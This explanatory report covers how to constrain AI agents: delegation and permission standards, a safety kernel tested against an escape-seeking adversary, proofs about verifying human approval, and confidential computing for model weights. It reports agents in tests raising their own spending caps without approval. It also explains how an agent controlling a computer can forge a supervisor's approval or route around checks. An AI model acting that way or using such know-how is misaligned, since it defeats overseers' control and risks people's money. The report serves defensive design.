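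| Aggregation bounds | The agent cannot combine permitted data to learn more than the task requires | Partial | Any mechanism that ties total use of information to the task |
| Temporal validity | Permission ends when the task ends or the supervisor cancels it | Substantial | Expiry that follows the task instead of the clock |
| Runtime enforcement | Separate software can refuse each action before it happens | Complete | A standard that puts every action through such software |
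| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can quietly change the record of who authorised what | Substantial | A way to join the logs of several organisations |

Sandboxes, which control what a program does to the machine it runs on, are rated "complete" for runtime enforcement. A sandbox can prevent an agent from deleting files, but it can't check whether a payment settles a real bill. The other "complete" rating goes to capability systems, but the evidence that they work across a whole network of agents is still conceptual.

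Aggregation bounds is the only requirement on which no family rated above partial. Surapani and colleagues think it needs a new kind of reasoning about whole sequences of actions. They consider it less urgent for a single agent with fixed tools because it does not delegate its authority. But a single agent can still make forty payments or reveal a supplier's prices.

Surapani and colleagues also rated three complete arrangements: one using MCP with OAuth, one using Bedrock Agents, and an invented example in which agents from two organisations worked together. None met the requirements for attenuation or aggregation bounds even partially, and the two-organisation example met none of the seven requirements. They attribute the failures on attenuation, aggregation and tracing between organisations to the components passing along a credential without a description of the task it is for.

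These ratings are judgements about published work, much of it preprints. Two of the researchers rated all 70 combinations separately, disagreed on nine and settled those by discussion. The seven requirements are a proposal, put forward in the review for others to criticise.

Even with better tokens, explicit delegation requires somebody to translate an instruction like "Pay Tuesday's bills" into suppliers, amounts and times that software can check. If the model does this, it sets its own limits, and a hidden instruction could widen them. The supervisor could confirm the translated rule, but that adds another approval, and the company would need evidence that she, not the agent, had confirmed it. Templates that a person has approved in advance avoid both problems for repetitive work such as paying invoices, but they suit a general-purpose assistant much less well.

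### A check that the agent cannot skip

Many products put the permission check inside the agent's own program, as a function that runs before each tool. An agent that can execute code there may be able to replace the function or call the tool without it. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, propose that a check needs four properties to count as control instead of a request for cooperation:

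- **Process separation.** The check runs in its own process, and the agent cannot change its code, settings or stored data.
- **The only path.** Every consequential action has to pass the check before it takes effect, and no other route exists.
- **Failing closed.** An unreachable or faulty check leads to a refusal. The agent also will not start without the check, and it halts consequential actions if the check disappears.
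- **Signed evidence.** Every allowed action enters a log that outsiders can verify, and part of the signature requires a key that the checking process does not hold.

Dobrin and Chmiel do not present any of the four as new, and the first two resemble Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. Anderson also wanted a checker small enough to verify completely, but Dobrin and Chmiel have verified only part of the kernel they built at ARYA Labs.

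The machine-checked part concerns failing closed. When the kernel stops responding, a circuit breaker refuses further actions, then lets one test request through after a waiting period. The verification tool Kani checked the function that makes this decision for all 12 possible inputs, which combine the breaker's three states, whether the waiting period has ended, and whether a test request is already under way. Another tool, Z3, proved for a simplified model that if a gate set to fail closed lets an action through, the kernel allowed that action and no communication error occurred.

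The proof is complete, but it covers only a small function and assumes that the function's three inputs are accurate. Dobrin and Chmiel list as an open question whether the breaker would still have accurate information about the kernel's state under heavy load. They tested token signing, the log and policy evaluation but did not prove them correct. The claim that no other path exists depends on how an operator sets up the system. A setup with a missing gate fails a checklist, and a background program looks for actions that bypassed a gate.

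They also tested the kernel against an adversary designed to escape, which controlled a self-improving program and attempted 1,000 changes to that program. The kernel refused all 704 changes that targeted the protected core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. The test assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key, and it covered only the kinds of attack that its designers had listed. No outside team had yet tried to break the system. An outside team should, because the developers' own tests can miss problems. After they rewrote the kernel in another programming language, a full daily test found nine differences in behaviour that a sampled test had missed.

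Dobrin and Chmiel object to using OAuth to authorise agents' actions because the agent holds the credential and decides when to use it. The objection is strong if the credential also works somewhere without a check. It is weaker for the invoice agent, whose token is useful only at the payment software, where the agent cannot avoid the check. In either design, the operator is still responsible for the policy. The kernel does not prevent prompt injection or stop an operator who signs a harmful policy, and it would allow forty payments of £490 if the policy allowed them.

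### The state of standards

Several of the building blocks are finished standards, including OAuth 2.0, Token Exchange and Rich Authorization Requests. According to Surapani and colleagues, OAuth 2.1, which MCP's authorisation rules depend on, was still a draft in August 2026. The document that covered more of the agent problem than any other was also a draft, proposed by individuals and not adopted by any working group. MCP's rules cover the connection between an agent's software and a tool, but not delegation from one agent to another.

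NIST's work is at an earlier stage. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents inside organisations, and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned against relying heavily on human approval and said companies were repeating old mistakes, such as giving agents a person's password or a token that lasts for months. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens.

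*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and colleagues at NIST and the research organisation MITRE (2026), sets out ten design principles. Published on 27 October, they cover both consumer and company uses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Preventing a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and access decisions that don't vary from one run to the next. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

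The project is meant to end with a practice guide containing worked examples from NIST's laboratories. On 10 November, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the demonstration as planned. That month, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still had a request for comments, and a draft description of the project had not appeared. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

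## How can a service know that a person gave the approval?

When the invoice agent asks for a payment above the daily cap, the payment software waits for the supervisor to click a button on her office computer, which sends the software a message reporting her approval. The software can check only that message. If the agent can operate her computer, read her email or use a browser in which she has logged in, it may be able to send the same message itself. She would never see the request, so her diligence wouldn't help.

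In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) ran each of ten models twenty times with a wallet service that requires the owner's approval to raise an agent's spending cap. Even with no attacker, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 raised its own cap in at least one run, and how often a model did so was unrelated to how capable it was. A company could therefore test its agent, see it respect the cap, then switch to another model that raises the cap without the company noticing.

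Circle, which runs the wallet service, now warns customers in its *Quickstart* never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives the one-time codes. Breckenridge and colleagues report that Circle added the warning after they disclosed their results. But customers still have to restrict access themselves, and an agent might reach the inbox through a stored password or a browser that is still logged in.

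### The computer in the middle

Breckenridge and colleagues reduce the situation to three parties: a person, a service that carries out approved actions, and a platform, the computer that carries all messages between the person and the service. They assume that the service is honest and does exactly what the person approved, and that the agent controls the platform completely, so it can read, change, invent or withhold any message. Few offices are that exposed, and Breckenridge and colleagues accept that sandboxes and narrow permissions often keep agents away from the approval. But agents have escaped from sandboxes through configuration mistakes, and a guarantee that holds when the agent controls the whole platform also holds when it controls only part of it.

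An approval protocol in this model starts with enrolment, which gives the service a verification key, *vk*. When the person approves a message *m*, such as "pay £12,000 to this account", the service obtains a proof, π. A function Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) then returns 1 if the proof is good and 0 if it isn't. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol "inalienable human-in-the-loop", or I-HITL, if it has two properties:

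- **Completeness.** If everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the person approves *m*, the service ends up with a proof for which Verify(*vk*, *m*, π) = 1.
- **Approval-binding.** Whatever the agent does, if it can produce a message *m*′ and a proof π′ with Verify(*vk*, *m*′, π′) = 1, then the person received a request for *m*′ and approved it.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. Payment software that rejects everything is approval-binding, and software that pays whenever anyone asks is complete.

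Approval-binding also ties each approval to one exact action, so the agent can't use the supervisor's approval of a paper bill to pay a different account. Common agent software often doesn't do this. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten agent runtimes, including three of the frameworks that Khan tested. In four of the eight cases they could measure, someone other than the approver could change the action after it was approved and before it was executed. By their reading of the runtimes' interfaces, none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. Most store the approval as an unsigned yes or no.

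### Why the agent can imitate the person

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can have both properties if all communication between the person and the service passes through the agent's machine (Theorem 4).

Suppose someone has designed a complete protocol for the supervisor's office computer. It has to specify what she does when a request arrives, such as which button she presses or which code she copies. The agent writes a program that does the same things. When the payment software requests approval to pay £12,000 to a fraudster, the agent sends the request to this program instead of to her screen, and the program returns an approval to the payment software.

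The payment software now receives exactly the messages it would have received if the supervisor had read and approved the request. Completeness requires it to accept in that case. Since it cannot distinguish the two cases, it must accept in both, and it pays a fraudster even though she never approved the request. The protocol is therefore not approval-binding.

The argument depends on the supervisor having no secret that the agent lacks, and the model assumes that nobody starts with one. It would hold even if the payment software had no bugs and the supervisor could do cryptography in her head, because the agent could do the same calculation. A password would help only until she first typed it into a computer under the agent's control, which could record it.

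A secret kept off the computer does help. Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, had already studied the same problem for online banking and internet voting, and Theorem 4 adapts their argument. They found that a person generally needs a trusted device to communicate securely with a server through a compromised computer, though the device can be as simple as a sheet of paper. In one voting scheme, each voter receives a sheet with a random code next to each candidate's name. She types her candidate's code into a computer she doesn't trust, and the election server looks it up. The computer can't determine which candidate the code stands for or work out another candidate's code. A code sheet works only for the messages printed on it, so it suits ballots much better than invoices, whose payees and amounts change every day.

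### What a trusted device has to add

The supervisor may have something outside the agent's reach, such as a phone or a bank's card reader. Breckenridge and colleagues call this a trusted entity and note that it could also be a place, like a bank branch. Whether it helps depends on how well the agent can interfere with messages to and from it. They give each direction of communication one of four labels.

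| Label | Can the agent read the messages? | Can the agent forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure (ins) | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic (auth) | Yes | No |
| Confidential (conf) | No | Yes |
| Secure (sec) | No | No |

The agent can block or delay messages on all four. Write H for the human, T for the trusted device and S for the service, and let ℓ(T→H) be the label on messages from the device to the human. Theorem 7 states that a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

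- **Human and device:** ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}
- **Device and service:** ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}

The device must either show the supervisor something the agent can't read or receive something from her that the agent can't forge. It must also either send the payment software something the agent can't read or receive something from it that the agent can't forge.

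A trusted device is necessary but not sufficient, because its links to the supervisor and to the payment software must also be strong enough. If the link between the supervisor and the device is too weak, the agent can imitate her to the device, which then signs a payment she never approved. If the link between the device and the payment software is too weak, the agent can enrol its own key, and the software then accepts the agent's signatures as if they came from her device.

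Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the conditions are enough by constructing protocols that meet them. In each protocol, the device makes and keeps a signing key and gives the service the matching verification key. If the service can receive authentic messages from the device, the device sends the verification key. If the service can only send confidential messages to the device, it sends a secret, which the device uses to sign its verification key. The agent can't do this because it doesn't have the secret.

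Approval works similarly. If the supervisor can send the device authentic messages, she approves the payment on the device, which signs it. If the device can only show her something in private, it displays the payment with a fresh code, and she types both into her ordinary computer. The agent gets the code only after she has decided, and the code works only for that payment. Either way of enrolling can be combined with either way of approving, which gives four protocols.

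The proofs treat codes and signatures as perfect. A real six-digit code gives the agent a one-in-a-million chance with each guess, so a service that used one would also have to limit the number of attempts.

### What the service can learn about a key

The payment software can identify a key but can't detect which device holds it, so it needs evidence that the supervisor's phone holds the key and that nobody else has a copy. Some devices can attest that they generated a key and report whether their owner can take it out. Breckenridge and colleagues call a key "extractable" if its owner can copy it and "encumbered" if she can't.

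The owner matters because she might not want to approve requests herself. A supervisor who is tired of approving payments could copy her key to the agent and let it approve its own requests. The table shows when the link between the device and the payment software is good enough.

| Key | Supervisor keeps the key to herself | Supervisor tries to delegate to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not attested, extractable | Fails | Fails |
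| Not attested, encumbered | Fails | Fails |
| Attested, extractable | Works | Fails |
| Attested, encumbered | Works | Works |

The surprising row is the one for a key that is encumbered but not attested. The key may be safe inside the phone, but the payment software can't verify that, so the key it enrolled could be one the agent made.

Breckenridge and colleagues call a method weak I-HITL if it works only when the supervisor keeps her key to herself, and strong I-HITL if it also works when she tries to delegate. With the weak form, a supervisor who approved a bad payment can blame the agent, and the company can't prove her wrong, because she could have given the agent her key. With the strong form, a valid proof is evidence that somebody approved the payment on the device. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask for such proofs under laws like the EU's AI Act, which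 doesn't specify how to show that human oversight took place.

### Why ordinary login methods fall short

The link between the supervisor and the device depends on the device's screen and buttons. Pressing a button sends only one bit, "yes", with no record of what she agreed to. If the agent controls the screen she is reading, it can show her a paper bill while the device signs a payment to a fraudster. A button therefore needs a screen that the agent can't imitate. She doesn't need that screen if she types the whole payment into a keypad on the device herself.

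| Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | Neither | An agent with access to the messages can read the code, which is not tied to a visible action |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Neither | A code approves anything within its time window, and the computer's screen shows the underlying secret at set-up |
| Security key without a screen | Neither | The owner can't see what the key is signing |
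| Push-approval app (Duo) | Neither | The service gets no evidence that a genuine app holds the key |
| World app, which verifies that its user is a unique human | Neither | Software can simulate the tap on the screen, and the service can't confirm that a face check took place |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key from the recovery phrase | Weak | The owner can copy the key by design |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key held by the device | Strong | Needs an app written for the purpose |
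| Wultra Talisman, a token with its own screen and keypad | Strong | Banks and other organisations issue it to their customers |
| Countersign, a phone app by Breckenridge and colleagues | Strong | Depends on the phone's operating system |

"Neither" means that the service can't verify the approval itself. Duo's app on Android could give the strong form if the service trusted Duo to check keys, display the exact text and report the answer honestly. The service would still be relying on Duo's report and would have no proof to show anyone else.

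Most of these methods work well for authentication, which is what they were designed for. A bank checking that its customer is logging in doesn't need her to read a particular sentence. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device, have the same limitation. As Kodathala and colleagues point out, a passkey signs a challenge but doesn't display it, so the user sees whatever the web page shows her.

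Payment law dealt with part of this problem before AI agents arrived. According to Kodathala and colleagues, European rules for remote payments require that the payer sees the amount and the payee and that the authentication code is linked to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The rules cover payments, but an agent can also delete files or change a supplier's bank details.

Moving a limit to the service's own computers also solves only part of the problem. In November 2026 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced limits on how much its customers' agents may trade. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports that the limits run on Coinbase's servers and that customers change them through an account protected by a password and a second factor. Coinbase concludes that an agent can't change its own permissions, which is true as long as the agent can't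 use the customer's logged-in browser or obtain the second factor.

Standards for this are still in development. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, announced a working group on how people delegate actions to agents. One of its aims is to clearly separate actions that a user starts from actions that an agent starts.

### Approving one payment by phone

Countersign is a working prototype for Android phones and iPhones. For the invoice agent, it would work as follows.

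1. The supervisor installs the app. Secure hardware in her phone makes a signing key that can't leave it. The payment software sends a random challenge, and the phone returns the verification key with attestation that answers the challenge. The software checks that the evidence comes from Google or Apple, that the app is genuine and that hardware holds the key. It then stores the verification key under her name.
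2. The agent requests £12,000 for a supplier. The payment software holds the request and writes out the message itself, with the payee, the account, the amount and a number it has never used before.
3. The message travels to her phone, possibly through the agent's computer. The app displays it.
4. She reads it, compares it with the order and touches the fingerprint sensor. The sensor sends its reading to the secure hardware, so other software can't fake her touch.
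5. The phone signs the exact text on the screen. The payment software checks the signature against the stored key and the payment it is holding, and only then instructs the bank.

If the agent changes the message on the way, she sees the changed version. If she approves it anyway, her signature will not match the payment on hold, and the software will refuse the payment. The number also stops the agent from reusing an old approval. The agent can still block the message, which leaves the supplier unpaid but loses no money.

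The model relies on the enrolled phone being the supervisor's. The company has to make sure of that, for example by enrolling her phone before it installs the agent. Otherwise the agent might enrol someone else's phone in her name.

The core of the system takes about 800 lines of code for the service and about 150 for each phone app, so it requires little programming. But it depends on the phone's operating system, which draws the screen. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a way around this that Google once offered, a confirmation screen controlled by secure hardware and designed to hold up even if the operating system has been compromised. Breckenridge and colleagues say Google has since deprecated it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. They want Google to bring it back and Apple to offer an equivalent.

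The guarantee is weaker on an iPhone. Android can report whether the operating system is intact, and its secure hardware enforces the fingerprint requirement. Apple's attestation doesn't reveal whether the owner has removed the system's built-in protections, and Countersign itself has to make sure that the key requires a fingerprint or face scan. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore have to assume that the iPhone's operating system is trustworthy. That assumption is least safe when a supervisor wants to delegate, because she controls the phone, and the strong form of I-HITL is meant to guard against such a supervisor.

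Attestation also shows the phone's state only at the moment of the check. The Android version requires a new report with every approval, but it could miss an attack on the system after the phone last restarted. The iPhone version could miss anything after enrolment. Nobody can enrol a phone while Google's or Apple's attestation servers are down. The prototype has no procedure for replacing a lost key.

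Whether a separate phone is worth having depends on how much the company trusts the computer that runs the agent. Kodathala and colleagues built an approval system that writes the approval message from the actual request instead of the agent's description of it. They tested it with 15 language models standing in for the approver. The models caught 30% of attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the system's message, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

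In the same study, a second device gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer. But the window gives no protection if the agent has taken over that computer, which is the case Countersign is designed for. If the company is confident in its sandbox, it would gain most by changing what the supervisor sees.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof from Countersign establishes that someone unlocked the key while the phone displayed a particular message. Breckenridge and colleagues deliberately leave out whether that person read or understood it. "Pay £12,000 to account 4471" may be accurate and still mean nothing to someone who doesn't know the supplier's account number. People can also tire of approval requests and stop reading them, as much with a fingerprint sensor as with a button. Kodathala and colleagues found that repeated requests still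 succeeded against their system 45% to 60% of the time. The approver in that test was simulated, so the figure is not a rate for people, but it shows that repeated requests can get approved even when the message is correct and well protected.

A series of approvals can do harm even if each one is harmless. Suppose the supervisor approves a higher spending limit for one large order and, an hour later, approves putting the old limit back. The agent can deliver the first approval and block the second. Both proofs are genuine, but the company is left with the higher limit, which nobody meant to keep. The payment software would have to handle this itself, perhaps by giving every increase an expiry time. Limits on the combined effect of permitted actions are also hard to enforce, because each action can be harmless on its own.

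The model also assumes that agents can't touch things. A supervisor could in principle build a machine to press the buttons for her, but Breckenridge and colleagues consider having to build one a significant barrier, and think she could hardly claim afterwards not to have known about it. Giving the device to a colleague would be easier, and they note that only a biometric check on every approval would prevent that. Their definitions leave out the problem of identifying a particular person, which matters a great deal for a company whose rules require two different people to approve large payments.

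The service decides which actions need approval, so a payment below the cap goes through without a proof. As with any permission check, this works only if the agent can't edit the payment software or find the bank credential. A remote service doesn't control the files on the agent's own computer, so a company that wants to protect them would have to move them behind a separate service that the agent can't modify.

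Breckenridge and colleagues consider the computers that run frontier models the most important unsolved case, because an agent working on them may be able to control the checks on itself. They propose starting with a service isolated from the agent, for instance in a hardware-protected area, and a trusted device that the agent also cannot reach.

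## What does encrypting a model protect?

Developers also hide a model's weights from the owner of the machine it runs on by using hardware-protected areas like the one Breckenridge and colleagues suggest for guarding approvals. The invoice company needs one because its rented server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

### Why the weights have to be readable somewhere

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network. Both are routine. Encryption in use, which would protect the weights while a processor calculates with them, is much harder. A model produces output by multiplying its input by its weights billions of times. Encryption turns a weight of 0.7 into an unrelated number, and multiplying by that number gives nonsense.

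*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats full decryption as a requirement for inference. In practice, "encryption in use" means confidential computing, where the weights are readable only inside a protected area called an enclave.

### Loading an encrypted model on a rented server

The company encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside a key service. To start the model, the server has to show the key service that it is running the right program in a genuine enclave. The table follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design.

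| Step | What happens | Who could read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | The company encrypts the weights and uploads them | Anyone who can reach the original files, including copies left over from training |
| 2. Start | The server copies the encrypted file and starts the enclave program, which contains no secrets | Nobody new, though a thief could keep the file and wait for a way to decrypt it |
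| 3. Report | The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program and signs a report containing it and a fresh public key made in the enclave | Nobody new, unless someone can forge the report |
| 4. Check | The key service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with its approved list | Anyone who can add a program to that list |
| 5. Release | The key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it | Anyone who controls the key service |
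| 6. Load | The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics chip (GPU) | The enclave program, and anyone who can break into it |
| 7. Run | The GPU calculates with the weights | Software inside the protected area, and anyone who can get past the hardware |

Someone watching the network at step 5 learns nothing useful, because only the enclave holds the private half of the fresh key. The key service is an easier target. If the company uses the cloud provider's own key service, an intruder who takes over the company's administrator account can gain permission to decrypt simply by editing a policy. The provider could do the same.

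The company could run the key service on its own machine, but then it has to protect the keys and verify the reports correctly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both are difficult. A third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. The research organisation RAND recommends this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. The design is more complicated for enclaves that have no permanent storage, because a key held only in memory disappears when the enclave shuts down.

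The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Someone has to read its code to check that it never sends the weights out, then confirm that the running version was built from that code. If engineers later find a flaw, they must remove the flawed version from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start that version, let it receive the key and then break into it.

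For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This leaves an intruder fewer chances to ask for the key.

### Where Nvidia draws the boundary

Early confidential computing protected only the main processor, but GPUs do most of a model's arithmetic. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines the first commercial system to cover both, on Nvidia's H100 chip. The system protects a virtual machine on the main processor and a region that can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. The connection between the two chips is outside the protected boundary, so the virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys when they start and encrypt everything sensitive they send across it.

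The weights are in plaintext inside the GPU. A hardware firewall blocks the rest of the machine from the protected region, but unlike the main processor, the GPU doesn't encrypt its memory. Nvidia considers a physical attack highly impractical because the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the wiring. The GPU also wipes its memory before another customer can use it.

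A cloud provider that can't read the weights can still stop the model, because whoever controls the server can refuse to start the enclave or cut its power. The design isn't meant to keep the model running.

Protection slows a model slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, an undated company post, compares the same server with protection on and off, running a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion weights on newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Across 14 combinations of text length and workload, protection reduced output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, or about 4% on average. The 98% of normal performance advertised in the post's headline is somewhat higher than the average of about 96% in these tests. NVIDIA was testing its own product, with software adjusted to suit it.

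### What outsiders could not check

Gu and colleagues could modify and observe only one part of the system, the driver code that Nvidia publishes. They had to infer how the GPU loads the software for its security processor, and could only speculate about how programs start on the GPU in protected mode. Two of Nvidia's descriptions also differ on which component writes the attestation report.

Where Gu and colleagues could measure it, the firewall did most of what Nvidia says. They read the whole address range through which a host computer controls the GPU, about 4.2 million locations. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of these control, so outsiders can't tell whether the exposure is harmless. Gu and colleagues also found unencrypted labels on the encrypted messages between the chips, from which an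 observer could sometimes infer the type of command. The labels reveal something about the chip's activity, but not the weights.

In their 2026 conference presentation *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues concluded that the system protects bulk data but not always the information around it, and that its proprietary parts are still hard to analyse. The security firm Census Labs found a similar limit when it tested Intel and Nvidia attestation on rented Google servers. The basic checks worked, but they depended on firmware that nobody outside the vendors could verify, so a company that uses confidential computing to avoid trusting its cloud provider has to trust the chip makers instead.

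### Attacks that vendors leave out of scope

The boundary also depends on who has physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, though an earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used it to extract attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs without protection. In the loading procedure, such a false report could cause the key service to send the data key to an unprotected machine.

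The chip makers don't dispute the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says physical attacks are out of scope and the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves an earlier statement to the same effect unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors. In response, some operators check that a machine is in a known data centre or accept only listed processors.

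This weakens the guarantee the invoice company wanted, that nobody outside the company, including the cloud provider's staff, can read the weights. Confidential computing should still stop a technician who has only an administrator's login. The company relies on the provider's guards, cameras and hiring to stop a technician who can open the server, much as Anderson's 1972 design assumed guards and locks around the computer.

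Unmitigated Risk, a blog on security hardware, lists physical attacks among other enclave failures, including one in which researchers reconstructed users' prompts from inside encrypted virtual machines. It attributes many of these failures to companies reusing technology for purposes its designers never intended. Intel's first enclaves, for example, were meant to protect copyrighted material on desktop computers.

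A different weakness affects models that developers install on customers' own devices. Many enclaves are too small or slow to run a whole language model, so some designs do the heavy arithmetic on an unprotected GPU and disguise the data with secret random noise. The enclave then subtracts the effect of the noise. Calculating that effect for new noise each time is slow, so designers prepare a small set of noise patterns in advance and mix them.

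Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this reuse breaks the protection. Every mixture combines the same few patterns, so an attacker who collects enough mixtures can work out the patterns and remove the disguise. Their attack recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about six minutes, even though they assumed that the enclave itself was perfect. They report that it also works on models with 405 billion weights. A buyer therefore has reason to ask whether the whole calculation stays inside the protected boundary, since vendors could describe either design as enclave-protected.

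### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need for an enclave because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. The simplest form of RSA, a widely used public-key system, already does this for multiplication. For example, a toy key might encrypt a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. It encrypts 2 as 8 and 3 as 27. Without decrypting either number, a computer can multiply 8 by 27 to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18, the encryption of 6.

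A language model needs addition and other operations as well as multiplication, and encryption schemes that support all of them do far more work for each step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, and judged in June 2025 that encrypted arithmetic was not mature enough for inference at that scale. In February 2026 Saini and colleagues still described it as often too slow when users expect quick answers. If encrypted arithmetic were a thousand times slower (an invented figure for illustration), a ten-second reply would take nearly three hours. Confidential computing added about 4% overhead in Nvidia's test.

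### Do the ciphers hold against AI?

All of this assumes that nobody can break the encryption, and AI systems have become good at looking for breaks. A symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, typically protects bulk data like the weights file, so breaking it would make a stolen file readable. Public-key systems sign the attestation reports and protect the data key on its way to the enclave, so breaking them would let an attacker forge a report or decrypt a previously recorded key release.

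AES looks safe so far. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had made the best attack on a weakened AES, which repeats its scrambling step 7 times instead of 10, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks that the attacker chooses. A model with 397 billion weights, at one byte each, fills only about 2³⁵ blocks, and a thief doesn't choose what is in them. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, argues that ciphers like AES are deliberately hard to untangle, so more searching by AI systems probably won't be enough to break them.

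Public-key systems need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut, which gives an attacker more to work with. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. Claude found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. This cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger HAWK keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Cryptography Engineering raises the concern that the attack used only known tools, applied more thoroughly than people had managed.

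The RSA records of autumn 2026 were mostly engineering achievements. RSA is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product forms the public key. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he used a known algorithm and about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000. AI coding agents helped write and tune the software. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports that later that month Steve Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with help from Claude and up to 2,048 GPUs.

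RSA keys in use typically have at least 2,048 bits. The blog post *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking an 862-bit key takes roughly 2⁷⁴ steps. The usual estimate for a 2,048-bit key is 2¹¹² steps, about 275 billion times as many. At Lu's speed, a million GPUs would need more than three million years to break one. Only a new algorithm would change that. In late November Elon Musk repeated a rumour that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, but no laboratory has said so publicly.

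Mathematical attacks have also made some progress. In September, researchers in California and France published an attack on RSA without padding, the extra data normally added to a message before encryption. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that it cuts the work for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰, after the attacker has sent billions of requests to a device that holds the key. Some hardware key modules and private AI services use this form of RSA, so a company that keeps its key in such a module should limit and log requests. In November, Google DeepMind's agents made an attack on 1,024-bit signatures 1,600 times more efficient, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian technology report, but keys of that size are already retired.

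On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards meant to replace RSA. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack doesn't break either standard. It would take a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Still, Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in the family of problems behind these standards. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that a group of outside cryptographers recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes built on different mathematics,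 and designing systems that can replace a scheme quickly.

For a company protecting weights, the advice matters most for files that a thief might store for years, because replacing a cipher protects new copies but not a file that somebody has already taken. A rival would gain little from a ten-year-old invoice model, but a model of the same age that could help someone make a weapon might still be dangerous.

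In the near term, an attacker would probably have more success attacking the software around the ciphers than the ciphers themselves. Before its work on the mathematics, Anthropic had found that Mythos could exploit programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries. An error in the code that checks attestation reports could expose the data key even if the ciphers had no flaws.

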